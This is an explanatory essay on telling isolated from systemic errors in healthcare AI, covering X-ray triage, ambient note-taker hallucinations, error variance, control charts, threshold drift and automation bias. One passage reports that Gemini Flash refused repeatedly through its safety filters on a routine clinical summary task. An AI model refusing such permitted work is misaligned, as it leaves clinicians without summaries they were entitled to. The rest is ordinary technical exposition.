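# Whether AI errors in healthcare are isolated or systemic, and how to tell

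## The question and the background it needs

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, estimate which patients are about to get worse and write up consultations. These tools sometimes make errors. An error can be an isolated accident, or it can be the first visible result of a systemic cause, meaning something built into the tool or its set-up that will produce the error again under the same conditions. The two need different remedies, and a single case rarely shows which has occurred.

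In the first of two invented events, a man comes to an emergency department with chest pain after a fall. He cannot stand, so a radiographer takes his chest film at the bedside with a portable machine. The hospital runs software that checks each new film for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), in which air leaks into the space around the lung and presses it inward. The software moves suspicious films to the top of the radiologist's list. It scores his film 0.41, below the alert threshold of 0.50, so the film keeps its ordinary place in the list. When a radiologist opens it four hours later and finds the collapse, the man is struggling to breathe and needs an urgent chest drain.

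At another clinic, a woman sees a cardiologist about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. An AI note-taker listens and drafts the note. It lists apixaban, a blood thinner often prescribed for her condition, under "current medication", although she does not take it and nobody mentioned it. The cardiologist signs the draft without noticing the error. Two weeks later, a pharmacist compares the note with the dispensing record and deletes the entry before anyone has acted on it. This example is invented, but staff surveyed for *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reported drafts containing medications that nobody had discussed.

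Each error could be isolated or systemic. The rim of air on the man's film was thin, a fold of bedsheet ran across it, and no detector catches everything. The note-taker generates its words partly by chance and may simply have produced a wrong one that afternoon. But the developer may also have trained the X-ray tool mostly on patients who stood upright in front of a fixed machine, so that it routinely scores bedside films too low. Similarly, the note-taker's training text may have paired atrial fibrillation with apixaban so often that the drug tends to appear whenever the diagnosis comes up and the conversation leaves the medication unspecified.

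If the errors are isolated, the staff treat the man and correct the woman's record. If they are systemic, the hospital has to stop using the X-ray tool on bedside films or lower its threshold for them, and someone should review the bedside films it left unflagged. The developer may also have to retrain the model or, in the worst case, recall it. Mistaking a systemic fault for bad luck leaves the next patient exposed to it. But if the hospital withdraws a sound tool after one miss, staff will be slower to read the X-rays of collapsed lungs that the tool would have moved up the queue.

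Different people also control the remedies. A clinician can correct a record and a hospital can switch off a tool, but retraining the tool requires the developer, and how much a hospital can demand of the developer depends partly on whether the tool counts as a medical device. The X-ray tool would count as one. FDA (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration's clearance file for a real tool of this type, requires the maker to report adverse events related to the device. The status of note-takers is less settled. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from the English health service and the UK device regulator, confirms that device regulation does not cover some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. The letter leaves users responsible for checking every output, and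 tells hospital boards to have clear incident reporting and contracts that let them address poor performance, including when the supplier updates the model. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that responsibility then falls on individual clinicians and trusts, and that regulators could treat similar products differently because of how their makers market them. In the United States, it remains unclear how the FDA views the full range of documentation tools, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

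### How an image or prediction model is made

The software in the X-ray case is a model, in effect a very long formula that uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into a score. It learns to recognise a collapsed lung from examples rather than from written rules. Developers collect old chest films and give each one a label, "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung", which is the answer the model should learn to predict. The label may come from a radiologist who looks at the film again, or from a program that searches the old written report.

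During fitting, the model scores a film, the training program compares the score with the label, and it shifts the weights slightly so that the same film would score closer to its label next time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes deep learning, the method behind today's general-purpose AI models, as working by this kind of adjustment after mistakes. A common measure of the mismatch is the logarithmic loss. If a film scores p, the penalty is −log p when the label is "collapsed lung" and −log(1 − p) when it is not. A film of a collapsed lung therefore gets a penalty of about 0.11 if it scores 0.90 and about 2.30 if it scores 0.10. Training lowers the total penalty over all the examples, and a type of film that makes up one example in a thousand usually contributes little to that total.

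Models that forecast a patient's course are built the same way. Their input is the patient's age, blood results and vital signs instead of pixels, and the label records what happened later, e.g. whether the patient went to intensive care within a day.

The tool flags a case when its score is above a threshold, which someone normally chooses after the tool has been trained. With a threshold of 0.40, the man's film would have gone to the top of the list, but so would every healthy film that scores between 0.40 and 0.50. The tool missed his case because of both the low score and the threshold, and a hospital or supplier can change the threshold without retraining the tool.

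Developers then test the model on cases it was not trained on. They usually summarize the result with two proportions. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool does not flag. The clearance file gives both for qXR-PTX-PE, a tool from the Mumbai company Qure.ai. About 74% of its training data came from India, 20% from the European Union and 4% from the United States. The test for collapsed lung used 613 American films from other sites, and three thoracic radiologists, each with at least ten years' experience, supplied the reference answers. They found a collapsed lung on 201 films. The tool flagged 190 of these, a sensitivity of 94.5% (95% confidence interval 90.4% to 97.2%), and left 397 of the other 412 unflagged, a specificity of 96.4%.

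So the tool missed eleven collapsed lungs. The sensitivity alone doesn't show whether those eleven films had anything in common, which a hospital with a miss of its own would want to know. The file compares results by sex and age group, which narrows the question somewhat. It also restricts the tool to reordering the list. A film without a flag still goes to routine review, and clinicians are not to rely on the result by itself. A miss therefore means that the patient waits longer, as the man in the example did, and it becomes a missed diagnosis only if the human reader also overlooks the collapse.

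### How a language model is made, and why its answers vary

NHS England's *AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* explains that an AI note-taker combines speech recognition with a language model to produce a draft for the clinician to check. The language model also consists of weights that training has adjusted, but its training begins without labels from doctors. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and the text itself supplies the right answer each time.

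The result is a base model that can continue almost any text fluently. Post-training fits it to a purpose. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, such as well-written consultation notes. They may also have people rate its answers and then adjust the weights to make preferred answers more likely, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In mathematics or programming, software that checks whether an answer is correct can replace the human rater. A supplier then builds the model into a product, with standing instructions, a template for the note and perhaps access to the patient's record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers often continue fine-tuning the model and changing the surrounding system after release, so the note-taker that the pharmacist complains about may have changed since it wrote the note.

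An X-ray model with fixed weights gives the same film practically the same score every time. A language model can write two different notes from one recording, and Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on this variability, trace the reasons step by step. At each point in the draft the model computes a score z for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

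p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here T is the temperature, a setting outside the model's weights. Software called the decoder then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats for the next token.

The tutorial works through a case with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Suppose the woman's draft has reached the words "current medication" and the four candidates are "none", "apixaban" and two other drugs, each a single token for simplicity. The draft would correctly read "none" in about 64 runs out of 100 and name apixaban in about 20. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the probability of "apixaban" to 0.087, and raising it to 2 increases the probability to 0.255, without any change to the weights. An operator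 can also use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. The note would then correctly read "none" every time, though it would name apixaban every time if that token had the highest score.

A single randomly drawn token can also affect much of what follows, because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next. Once the draft contains "apixaban", the model is likely to add a dose, which makes the false entry more convincing.

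Many products offer a temperature of zero, which usually means greedy decoding, but they may still return different notes on repeated runs. Suppliers process requests from many customers in batches, and Hydari and Iqbal explain that a change in batch size can change the order in which the chips add numbers, and therefore the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that, at temperatures above zero, such numerical differences have a significant effect on tokens with a probability between roughly 0.2 and 0.8, and a negligible effect near 0 or 1. The supplier may also have changed the model between runs, or the product may have fetched a different part of the patient's record, giving the second run a different input.

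### The vocabulary of patient safety

People who study harm in hospitals had terms for it before AI tools arrived. *Exploring medical error taxonomies and human factors in simulation-based healthcare education* (Skrisovska, Schwarz and colleagues, 2025) defines a medical error as an act of omission or commission, in planning or execution, that contributes or could contribute to unintended harm to a patient. The missing alert looks like an omission and the invented drug like a commission. The definition fits a little awkwardly because it describes people's acts, while a tool's output does harm mostly through what people then do or fail to do, such as the cardiologist signing off on the apixaban entry.

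An adverse event is an injury caused by medical care rather than by the underlying disease. AHRQ PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from a US federal agency for healthcare quality, cites an older study that counted such an injury only if it prolonged the hospital stay or left a disability at discharge. The man's collapsed lung is not an adverse event because it came from his fall, but his deterioration during the four hours in the queue may well be one. An adverse event can also happen without an error. The primer describes a patient who had a stroke during a heart examination that the doctors had good reason to perform and performed properly. Even highly trained reviewers of patient records usually agree only moderately on whether an adverse event took place.

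A near miss is an error that causes no injury. AHRQ PSNet uses the term whether early detection or luck spared the patient. The US Military Health System's *Patient Safety Event (PS Event)* (2023) limits it to events that never reached the patient, and calls those that reached the patient but did no damage "no-harm events". If the woman had taken one apixaban tablet without ill effect, PSNet would class her case as a near miss and the Military Health System would class it as a no-harm event. The broader PSNet definition is easier to apply to AI tools, because it is hard to say when a false line in a record "reaches" anyone.

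None of these terms gives a rate, because a rate needs a denominator, in this case the number of times the tool was used. Three notes with invented drugs are 1 in 100 at a clinic with 300 notes and 1 in 10,000 at a clinic with 30,000, even though both clinics have the same number of complaints. The denominator for sensitivity is the number of patients who had the condition (201 of the 613 in the clearance test). A hospital that uses the tool daily seldom knows that number, because a collapsed lung that neither the tool nor a person notices is not counted.

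### Three questions in one

To ask whether an error is isolated or systemic is to ask three things at once, and the answers can come apart.

Saying that an error recurs can mean that the tool repeats it on the same input or that it also affects other patients. If the unchanged X-ray tool reads the man's film a second time, it will score it 0.41 again, but this is little evidence of how it will score the next patient's film. The false apixaban entry might not reappear when the clinic reruns the recording, but the same error could still appear in someone else's note the following week.

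An error follows a pattern if it is more likely in some describable group, such as patients X-rayed at the bedside or patients with atrial fibrillation. A tool can keep missing collapsed lungs month after month without anyone finding such a group, with the misses scattered across young and old patients and across portable and fixed machines.

An error that follows a pattern can come from training or from another source. Suppose bedside films do score too low. The developer may have had few of them to train on, in which case more examples may help. Or the hospital's own software may crop bedside films before they reach the model. Staff would see the same pattern either way, but if cropping is the cause, retraining is the wrong repair and switching off the cropping would quickly fix the problem. Conversely, an error that comes from training can look random. If the note-taker's training left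 "apixaban" with a probability of 0.2 at that point in the draft, the cause is systemic, yet the drug could appear in one run and be absent from the next four. A clinic that saw only one such note would have good reason to call it chance.

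## What random, systematic and shared errors are

An error is repeatable if the model makes it again when given the same input. The model misses the man's collapse on every run. The false apixaban entry may recur on only some runs, and the clinic would have to rerun the same recording many times to learn how often.

A systematic error is more likely for an identifiable class of patients or inputs than for the rest. Establishing this requires comparing two error rates, such as the share of collapsed lungs that a tool misses on bedside chest X-rays and the share it misses on upright ones. Rerunning the tool on one X-ray cannot provide that comparison. If the tool misses 30% of collapsed lungs on bedside X-rays and 5% on upright ones, the error is systematic, even though the tool does not fail on every bedside X-ray.

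An isolated error is one for which nobody has found such a class after an adequate search, so a better search can change the classification. A hospital may have compared men with women and old patients with young ones and found no difference, but it still can't call the man's miss isolated if it never compared bedside films with upright ones.

A shared error recurs across hospitals, or across different models, because of a common cause. Every hospital that bought the X-ray tool is exposed to its weaknesses. Two note-takers from competing suppliers may both invent apixaban because both suppliers built on the same language model. But the same mistake in two places can be a coincidence, so calling an error shared requires some evidence of a common cause.

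An error cannot be both systematic and isolated, but the other labels can overlap. The man's miss could be both repeatable and isolated. The apixaban entry could be systematic and shared even though it rarely reappears when the clinic reruns the recording.

Other writers define these categories differently. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (Patterson, South and colleagues, 2026), a guide to software that extracts facts from medical records, calls errors systematic when they share one cause, such as a term missing from the program's dictionary. A single fix then removes them all. Random errors, such as new misspellings, have no common cause, and the guide advises developers to document them and decide whether the remaining error rate is acceptable. Its third category is hallucinations, meaning content that a language model invents without support in the source.

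That definition classifies an error by its cause, which suits a developer who can inspect the program. A hospital usually sees a pattern long before anyone knows its cause. The third category is also doubtful in the note-taker's case. If the false apixaban appears mainly in notes about atrial fibrillation, the error is systematic whatever its cause, and Patterson and colleagues themselves recommend testing whether error patterns correlate with prompt wording, input length or type of concept.

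### Two models with the same error rate

An overall error rate does not show whether a model keeps failing on the same cases. A short piece of algebra separates the two possibilities. Let p_i be the probability that the model errs on case i in a single run, where a case is one patient's film or recording, and let p be the average of p_i over all cases. Someone who picks a case at random and runs it once gets an error (counted as 1) or no error (counted as 0), and the variance of that outcome is p(1 − p). It splits exactly into two parts:

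p(1 − p) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + variance of p_i

The first part measures how much the outcome changes when the same case runs again, and the second measures how much the cases differ in their risk of error. The average of p_i(1 − p_i) is p minus the average of p_i², and the variance of p_i is the average of p_i² minus p², so their sum is p − p². *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), a study of how to compare language models reliably, uses the same split and calls the parts prediction variance and data variance.

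Suppose two models both err 10% of the time, so that p(1 − p) is 0.09 for each. The first errs with probability 0.1 on every case, so its p_i never varies and the split is 0.09 + 0. The second always fails on one tenth of the cases and never on the others, so rerunning it gives the same errors and the split is 0 + 0.09. Real models can fall anywhere between these two. A model that fails half the time on a fifth of the cases, and never on the others, also has a 10% error rate, but its split is 0.05 + 0.04.

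The split also gives the probability that an error repeats. If a model errs on a randomly chosen case, the probability that it errs again on a second run is p + Var(p_i)/p. This is 0.1 for the first model, 1 for the second and 0.5 for the one in between. Doctors can rarely be tested this way, because they cannot forget their first reading of a film.

Settings such as temperature can shift variation between runs to variation between questions, or the reverse. On CRUXEval, a programming test, Wang found that most of the variation was between runs at a temperature of 0.8 and between questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. A clinic that asks its supplier to lower the temperature may therefore get a note-taker that is more consistent but no more accurate. With greedy decoding, variation between runs disappears (apart from the rounding effects described earlier), and every p_i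 becomes 0 or 1.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's error against the correct answer instead of the model's average. It splits the error over repeated runs into bias² + variance and calls the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A value of 0 means that every error is consistent. For outcomes that are either right or wrong, with squared error, bias² is p_i² and variance is p_i(1 − p_i), so the first model in the example scores 0.9 and the second scores 0. Across the language models tested, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, so longer reasoning may produce errors that a single rerun does not reproduce.

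### Subgroups, and what "random" means

The variance of p_i can be split again, into differences between subgroups and differences within them:

variance of p_i = variance of the subgroup error rates + average variance inside the subgroups

The variance calculation weights each subgroup by its size. Suppose the X-ray tool misses 10% of collapsed lungs overall, but 30% on the fifth of films taken at the bedside and 5% on the rest. The total variance in misses is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. All of it is variance between films, because the tool gives each film the same score every time. The variance between the two subgroups is 0.2 × 0.20² + 0.8 × 0.05², or 0.01, and the remaining 0.08 is variance within them.

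So a sixfold difference in risk explains only a ninth of the variance. The problem is still substantial, because bedside films make up a fifth of the films but 60% of the misses. The 0.08 means that "bedside" leaves most of the tool's behaviour unexplained, since the tool reads many bedside films correctly and gets some upright ones wrong.

Suppose someone rechecks the bedside films and finds that the tool misses every collapse where a fold of bedsheet crosses the rim of air, and no others. Such folds appear on 30% of the bedside films. Splitting the bedside films by whether they have a fold gives three subgroups instead of two. The part of the variation between subgroups then rises from 0.01 to 0.052, and the part within them falls to 0.038. The tool's errors are the same as before, but just over half of the variation that looked random now follows a known pattern.

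Whether an error is random therefore always depends on how the cases are described. This tool's misses look random to someone who knows only that each patient has a collapsed lung, but someone who had every pixel of the images and a copy of the software could predict every miss. The same is true of the note-taker. Its decoder gets its "random" draws from a program that returns the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed, but a clinician reading the note does not have the seed, so the draw is in practice random to them.

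Whether an error looks random or systematic also depends on what counts as running "the same case" again. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) apply the split to public test questions, varying each question with typing errors, extra spaces or paraphrases that leave the right answer unchanged. These changes accounted for up to half of the variance in some models' results. The researchers ran each version only once and acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation between runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides the variance into nine terms, including the item, the wording and the combination of the two. A clinic could rerun one recording, or it could have a doctor hold the same consultation in slightly different words. An error that looks stable in the first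 test may come and go in the second.

Any error counts as "systematic" if the class is narrow enough, since the tool misses 100% of films identical to the man's. To keep the distinction from being arbitrary, the class has to include other patients, and staff have to be able to recognise its members before they know whether the tool was right. "Bedside films with a fold across the rim" meets both conditions, but "films that the tool gets wrong" fails the second.

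### Cases that strain the definitions

Even a fully deterministic model's error count varies by chance, because the cases it sees vary. If the X-ray tool always fails on the same tenth of possible films, a hospital that sees 100 collapsed lungs a month should expect ten misses, with a standard deviation of three. Seven misses in May and thirteen in June may mean only that different patients came in. Wang gives a similar example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Even if neither model ever changes an answer, the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard deviation of about five, so a two-point lead is not reliable evidence that the second model is better.

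An error can also recur every time a tool reads one unusual input but not occur on similar inputs. If the tool misses the man's collapse on every rerun but flags the collapse on each of 50 other bedside films with thin rims and folded sheets, the miss is repeatable and, as far as these tests show, isolated. Its cause is still in the model's weights and would produce the same miss if the tool read that film again, but no other patient will have exactly that film. This conclusion is provisional, because 50 films without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6% (at 95% confidence).

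Some omissions vary from run to run but still concentrate on one finding. *Stochastic Incompleteness* (2026), a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives an example. The author ran eight language models 50 times each through a 30-step conversation about one standardised case of STEMI, a severe type of heart attack. The last step asked for a comprehensive summary, which the author scored against 16 clinical elements, including the blockage of the left anterior descending artery, which supplies the front of the heart.

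Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, named the blockage in only 22% of its summaries, although it identified it correctly when asked directly. The preprint reports an equally large gap between direct answers and summaries for cardiac rehabilitation, and a gap of 50 percentage points for a new heart murmur. The author found no invented facts in the 100 summaries from Scout and its sister model Maverick. The omissions are hard to catch because a clinician who reads one accurate summary has no sign that the most important finding is missing.

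The preprint calls these omissions stochastic rather than systematic. That is fair across runs, since nobody could predict which summary would leave out the blocked artery, but it looks wrong across findings. Scout included about 55% of the elements overall, so if omissions were spread evenly, each element would be missing from about 45% of the summaries, with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points over 50 independent runs. The blocked artery was missing from 78%, more than four standard deviations higher. The omission is therefore random across runs but systematic across findings, and the definitions allow both descriptions as long as one says which comparison is meant.

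By contrast, Gemini Flash, a Google model, failed consistently from run to run in the same experiment. It averaged only 16% of the elements because its safety filters kept producing refusals. A single rerun would have shown that this error was repeatable, whereas a single rerun of Scout might have included the artery and given false reassurance.

There is little evidence beyond these examples. One case cannot show whether Scout would leave a blocked artery out of other patients' summaries. The preprint found no significant correlation between accuracy and consistency across eight models and concludes that the two are independent, but eight models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship.

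### Common causes and special causes

Factories faced a version of this problem a century ago. Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs observed that no manufacturer can make all units of a product identical. His *Quality Control Charts* (1926) described a controlled product as one that varies over time by no more than a system of chance causes can account for. Quality engineers now distinguish common-cause variation, which is always present in a stable process, from special-cause variation. *Understanding and managing variation* (Bowen and Neuhauser, 2013) defines special-cause variation in healthcare as an unpredictable deviation whose cause is not an intrinsic part of the process.

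Shewhart's control chart helps tell the two apart. Staff plot the error rate each month and draw limits around its long-run average, usually three standard deviations either side. For a tool that misses 10% of collapsed lungs in a hospital that sees 100 a month, the limits are 1 and 19 misses, so 14 misses in a month need no special explanation but 25 do. If the hospital saw only 25 collapsed lungs a month, the upper limit would rise from a miss rate of 19% to 28%. *The I′-chart* warns that software defaults often steer healthcare staff towards a single type of chart whether or not it suits their data, which can produce misleading signals.

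*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) applies these ideas to AI with a hypothetical tool that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure. Blood pressure fluctuates, so the forecasts will always be somewhat off. The paper treats this common-cause error as acceptable if it stays within the maker's specification, for instance within 5 mmHg of the true value 95% of the time. A special cause would be a new hospital guideline for treating low pressure, after which the same medication history no longer predicts the same outcome. The paper also cites a real model that predicted which emergency patients would need admission. Its performance fell when COVID-19 changed two of its inputs, patients' breathing rates and how they arrived at hospital.

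A miss rate that stays at 10% month after month comes from the tool, its threshold and the way the hospital uses it, and it will stay there until someone changes one of them. Older texts call these common causes "chance causes", which can wrongly suggest that a steady error rate is bad luck and that there is nothing to repair. W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who brought Shewhart's methods into management, treated common causes as faults in the system that management is responsible for fixing. In a passage quoted by the Deming Institute, he estimated that the system accounts for 94% of troubles and special causes for 6%. He based this estimate on his own experience, and it gives no reason to expect the same proportions among AI errors. His reasoning still applies to AI, because urging radiologists to be more careful will not change the score that the software gives a film.

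*Statisticians Report to Management 1972* (1972) lists confusing common and special causes among the most costly mistakes in administration and says that it increases variation. A hospital would make this mistake if it lowered the alert threshold after every miss and raised it after every false alarm. Each adjustment would respond to one patient who happened to arrive, and the tool would behave less consistently than if staff had left the threshold alone. If 10% is too high, the hospital should choose a better threshold once, using evidence from many films, or get a better tool.

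But a control chart detects change, so it can miss an error that was there from the start. If the X-ray tool has scored bedside films too low since it was installed, those misses are already part of the average that staff use to set the limits. The chart will show nothing unusual for years while the tool keeps scoring the same class of patients too low. Staff would see the fault only if they charted bedside films separately and compared their average with that of the other films. The blood-pressure specification has the same weakness, because the 5% of bad forecasts it permits could fall mostly on patients with one condition.

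Feng and colleagues use "isolated" in another sense, for a special cause that affects a single observation, which makes that observation an outlier with its own explanation. If an adequate search finds no high-risk class for an error, the error may instead be part of the tool's ordinary common-cause variation, in which case similar errors will continue at the usual rate.

### Why it matters whether hospitals share a fault

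Suppose a tool is used on 100,000 patients, spread evenly over 100 hospitals, and has a 1% chance of error on each patient. If the errors are independent, the expected total is 1,000 and the standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31, so the total will almost always lie between 900 and 1,100.

The errors could instead come from a software fault, such as an update that misreads images from a common type of scanner. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the fault is present, and that if it is, it causes an error in 10% of patients. All the hospitals run the same version, so either all of them have the fault or none does. The total number of errors is then 0 with a probability of 0.9 and about 10,000 with a probability of 0.1. The average is still 1,000, but the total will practically never be near 1,000.

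Between these extremes, each hospital might have its own independent 10% chance of the fault, perhaps because local staff configure the software. About ten hospitals would then have it, give or take three, with about 100 errors each. The total would again average 1,000, but with a standard deviation of about 300, compared with about 3,000 when either all the hospitals have the fault or none do. A patient who doesn't know whether the fault is present faces the same 1% risk in all three arrangements, so the average error rate can't be used to tell a steady, low number of errors from a small chance of a very large number at once.

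A shared fault is also harder to notice by comparing hospitals. If ten of 100 hospitals have 100 errors each and the rest have none, the ten stand out. If all 100 have about 100 errors each, none stands out, and each may assume that its error rate is normal for the tool. To find the fault, someone would have to compare the tool with human readers, a different product or its own results before the update. However, a single hospital can protect the other 99 by tracing the fault and reporting it, provided that the supplier acts on the report.

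A hospital might hope to protect itself by running a second supplier's tool on the same films. If the two tools miss case i with probabilities p_i and q_i, and their separate runs are independent, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen case is:

p × q + covariance of p_i and q_i

Two tools that each miss 10% of collapsed lungs will both miss only 1% if the covariance between their errors is zero. If they always fail on the same X-rays, the covariance is 0.09 and they both miss 10%, so the second tool catches nothing that the first one missed. Wang found that language models with similar overall accuracy also tend to perform similarly on individual questions, and attributed this to similar training data and methods. The tests covered subjects such as mathematics and programming, so the overlap between two X-ray tools could be larger or smaller. To measure it, the hospital has to run both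 tools on the same patients and count the collapsed lungs that both miss, because it can't calculate the overlap from the suppliers' published sensitivities.

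## Which errors come from training and which from elsewhere

When two X-ray tools miss the same collapsed lungs, the cause may be similar training or something outside both tools, such as hospital software that crops the films.

By one argument, searching for an error's origin seems unnecessary. A model's weights and input together determine its output, and training set the weights. Every wrong output would therefore come from training, and every error would be systemic because every copy of the model has those weights.

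The first premise is nearly true. It leaves out the alert threshold and the note-taker's sampling temperature and random draws, but a defender of the argument can count these as part of the input.

The fact that training fixed a model's weights doesn't show that an error comes from training, because the same weights also produce the correct outputs. In its clearance test, Qure.ai's tool flagged 190 collapsed lungs and missed 11, using the same trained weights for all of them. So the fact that training fixed those weights can't explain why the tool missed those 11. If it were enough to attribute an error to training, every error could also be attributed to the input, since a different film would have received a different score.

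The conclusion is then flawed because where an error came from does not determine whether it will recur. An error from training may affect only one film, while the cropping software can spoil films every day even though training had no part in it. If "systemic" means only that the same weights will treat the same input the same way, then every error of a deterministic model is systemic, and the term doesn't help a hospital decide whether to correct one record or withdraw a tool.

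### A counterfactual test

An error comes from training if a feasible change to the data, the labels or the objective (the quantity that training is designed to minimise or maximise) would have prevented it, even with the same input, settings and use of the tool.

Suppose the developer trained the X-ray tool on few bedside films, and a version trained on several thousand more scores the man's film 0.63, above the threshold. The film and the threshold are the same, so the original miss came from training. Suppose instead that the hospital's software had cut off the strip of the film that shows the air. No sensible retraining would then raise the score, because the miss came from the hospital's software.

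A change to training, such as collecting more bedside films or having radiologists check the labels, is "feasible" only if the developer could have made it without knowing the case in advance. Otherwise every error would count as a training error, because a developer could prevent any particular miss by adding that film, correctly labelled, to the training data. The change must also leave the tool usable, which rules out training a model to flag every film so that it never misses a collapse.

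Hospitals can rarely run this test themselves, because they can't retrain a supplier's model. Even a developer learns little from retraining once. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so a film that scores close to the threshold may cross it when the model is retrained on the same data. The developer would have to train several versions with the extra bedside films and several without. If nine in ten versions without them miss the man's collapse, and only one in ten with them does, the shortage of bedside films is a likely cause.

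An error can have more than one origin. For example, a lower threshold would also have prevented the man's miss. The other origins can be tested in a similar way, by checking whether a feasible change in the input, the settings or the use would have prevented the error with the model unchanged.

### Faulty or missing input

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions* examined an AI that uses ECGs to estimate a person's risk of atrial fibrillation. In a small sample, moving the chest electrodes up or down often shifted the estimate by two or three risk levels. A hurried nurse may misplace the electrodes once, but if a clinic teaches its staff the wrong position, the same error will affect many patients.

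Better training might still help with some faulty inputs. A developer could, for example, train the model to recognise ECGs recorded with misplaced electrodes. *A Study of the Frequency of Lead Reversal* found that one hospital's automatic ECG reading recognised none of the recordings on which human readers agreed that electrodes were in the wrong place. Since the readers could see the fault in the recordings, a model might learn to detect it too. Training cannot help when the information is missing, as it would be if the note-taker's microphone was off while the woman listed her medication.

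### Settings, integration and software updates

A tool can also fail because something around it changed. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* describes a case in Scotland where researchers ran a commercial breast-screening AI called Mia on past mammograms from 55,916 women. With the standard threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of them for further tests, so the supplier calculated a higher threshold for the site. Even then, the monthly recall rate jumped on different dates for different X-ray machines, and those dates matched an upgrade of the machines' own software.

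Mia would have recalled between 8% and 13% of women each month before the software upgrade and between 24% and 39% afterwards, although Mia itself had not changed. The first human reader's recall rate stayed in roughly the same range. Using a separate threshold for each software version brought Mia's overall recall rate down to 13.0%, and at those thresholds it would still have caught 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found.

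Mia's settings clearly contributed to the false alarms, since new thresholds removed many of them without retraining. Training on images from the upgraded machines might also have made Mia less sensitive to the difference, but the developer could not have used those images if they did not exist when it collected its data. Whether training counts as another cause therefore depends on when the images became available. The same weakness would be harder to excuse in a later version of Mia.

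*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with a Google tool. The researchers set the tool's threshold using 2016 data, then ran it at 12 London screening sites in 2023 without letting it affect care. In roughly the first two weeks, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one of the two screening services and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After the researchers adjusted the threshold, the tool's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

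The tool could still tell cancers from healthy breasts as well as before. Its area under the curve, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen breast with cancer higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.98 both in the old data and at the London sites. The scores still ranked the images in much the same order, but the old threshold was at the wrong point in that ranking. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, setting a separate threshold for each of three types of machine reduced the number of mammograms that an AI flagged by nearly a third.

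### Human use and automation bias

The cardiologist who signed the note with the false apixaban entry may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In such cases, the model's error and the human's error can have different causes, and experiments can partly separate them.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced readers from the NHS breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same 60 six weeks later with marks from a commercial tool. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool missed. On these, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The tool may well have missed these cancers because of its training. But the readers had found many of them in the same images without AI, so the drop in their sensitivity came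 from how they used the tool.

The size of that loss is uncertain. Everyone read the mammograms without AI first, so the design can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second reading. On 14 healthy cases where the tool raised a false alarm, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, the opposite of what uncritical acceptance would produce. Greater reluctance to recall women in the second round could explain both this rise and the fall in sensitivity. Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little experience of working with AI, and quotes an editorial warning that even experienced radiologists, once used to a good tool, might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

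A randomised trial gives firmer evidence that wrong advice affects doctors' answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who worked through six written cases after completing 20 hours of training in using AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations for each case, but the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations offered to half of the physicians. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The physicians offered flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

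The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so ChatGPT's training can't explain them. The 14-point gap is between physicians who received some flawed advice and those who received only sound advice. No group worked unaided, so the trial can't show how much worse the physicians did with flawed advice than they would have done alone. The average also includes three cases in which everyone received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about twice as large.

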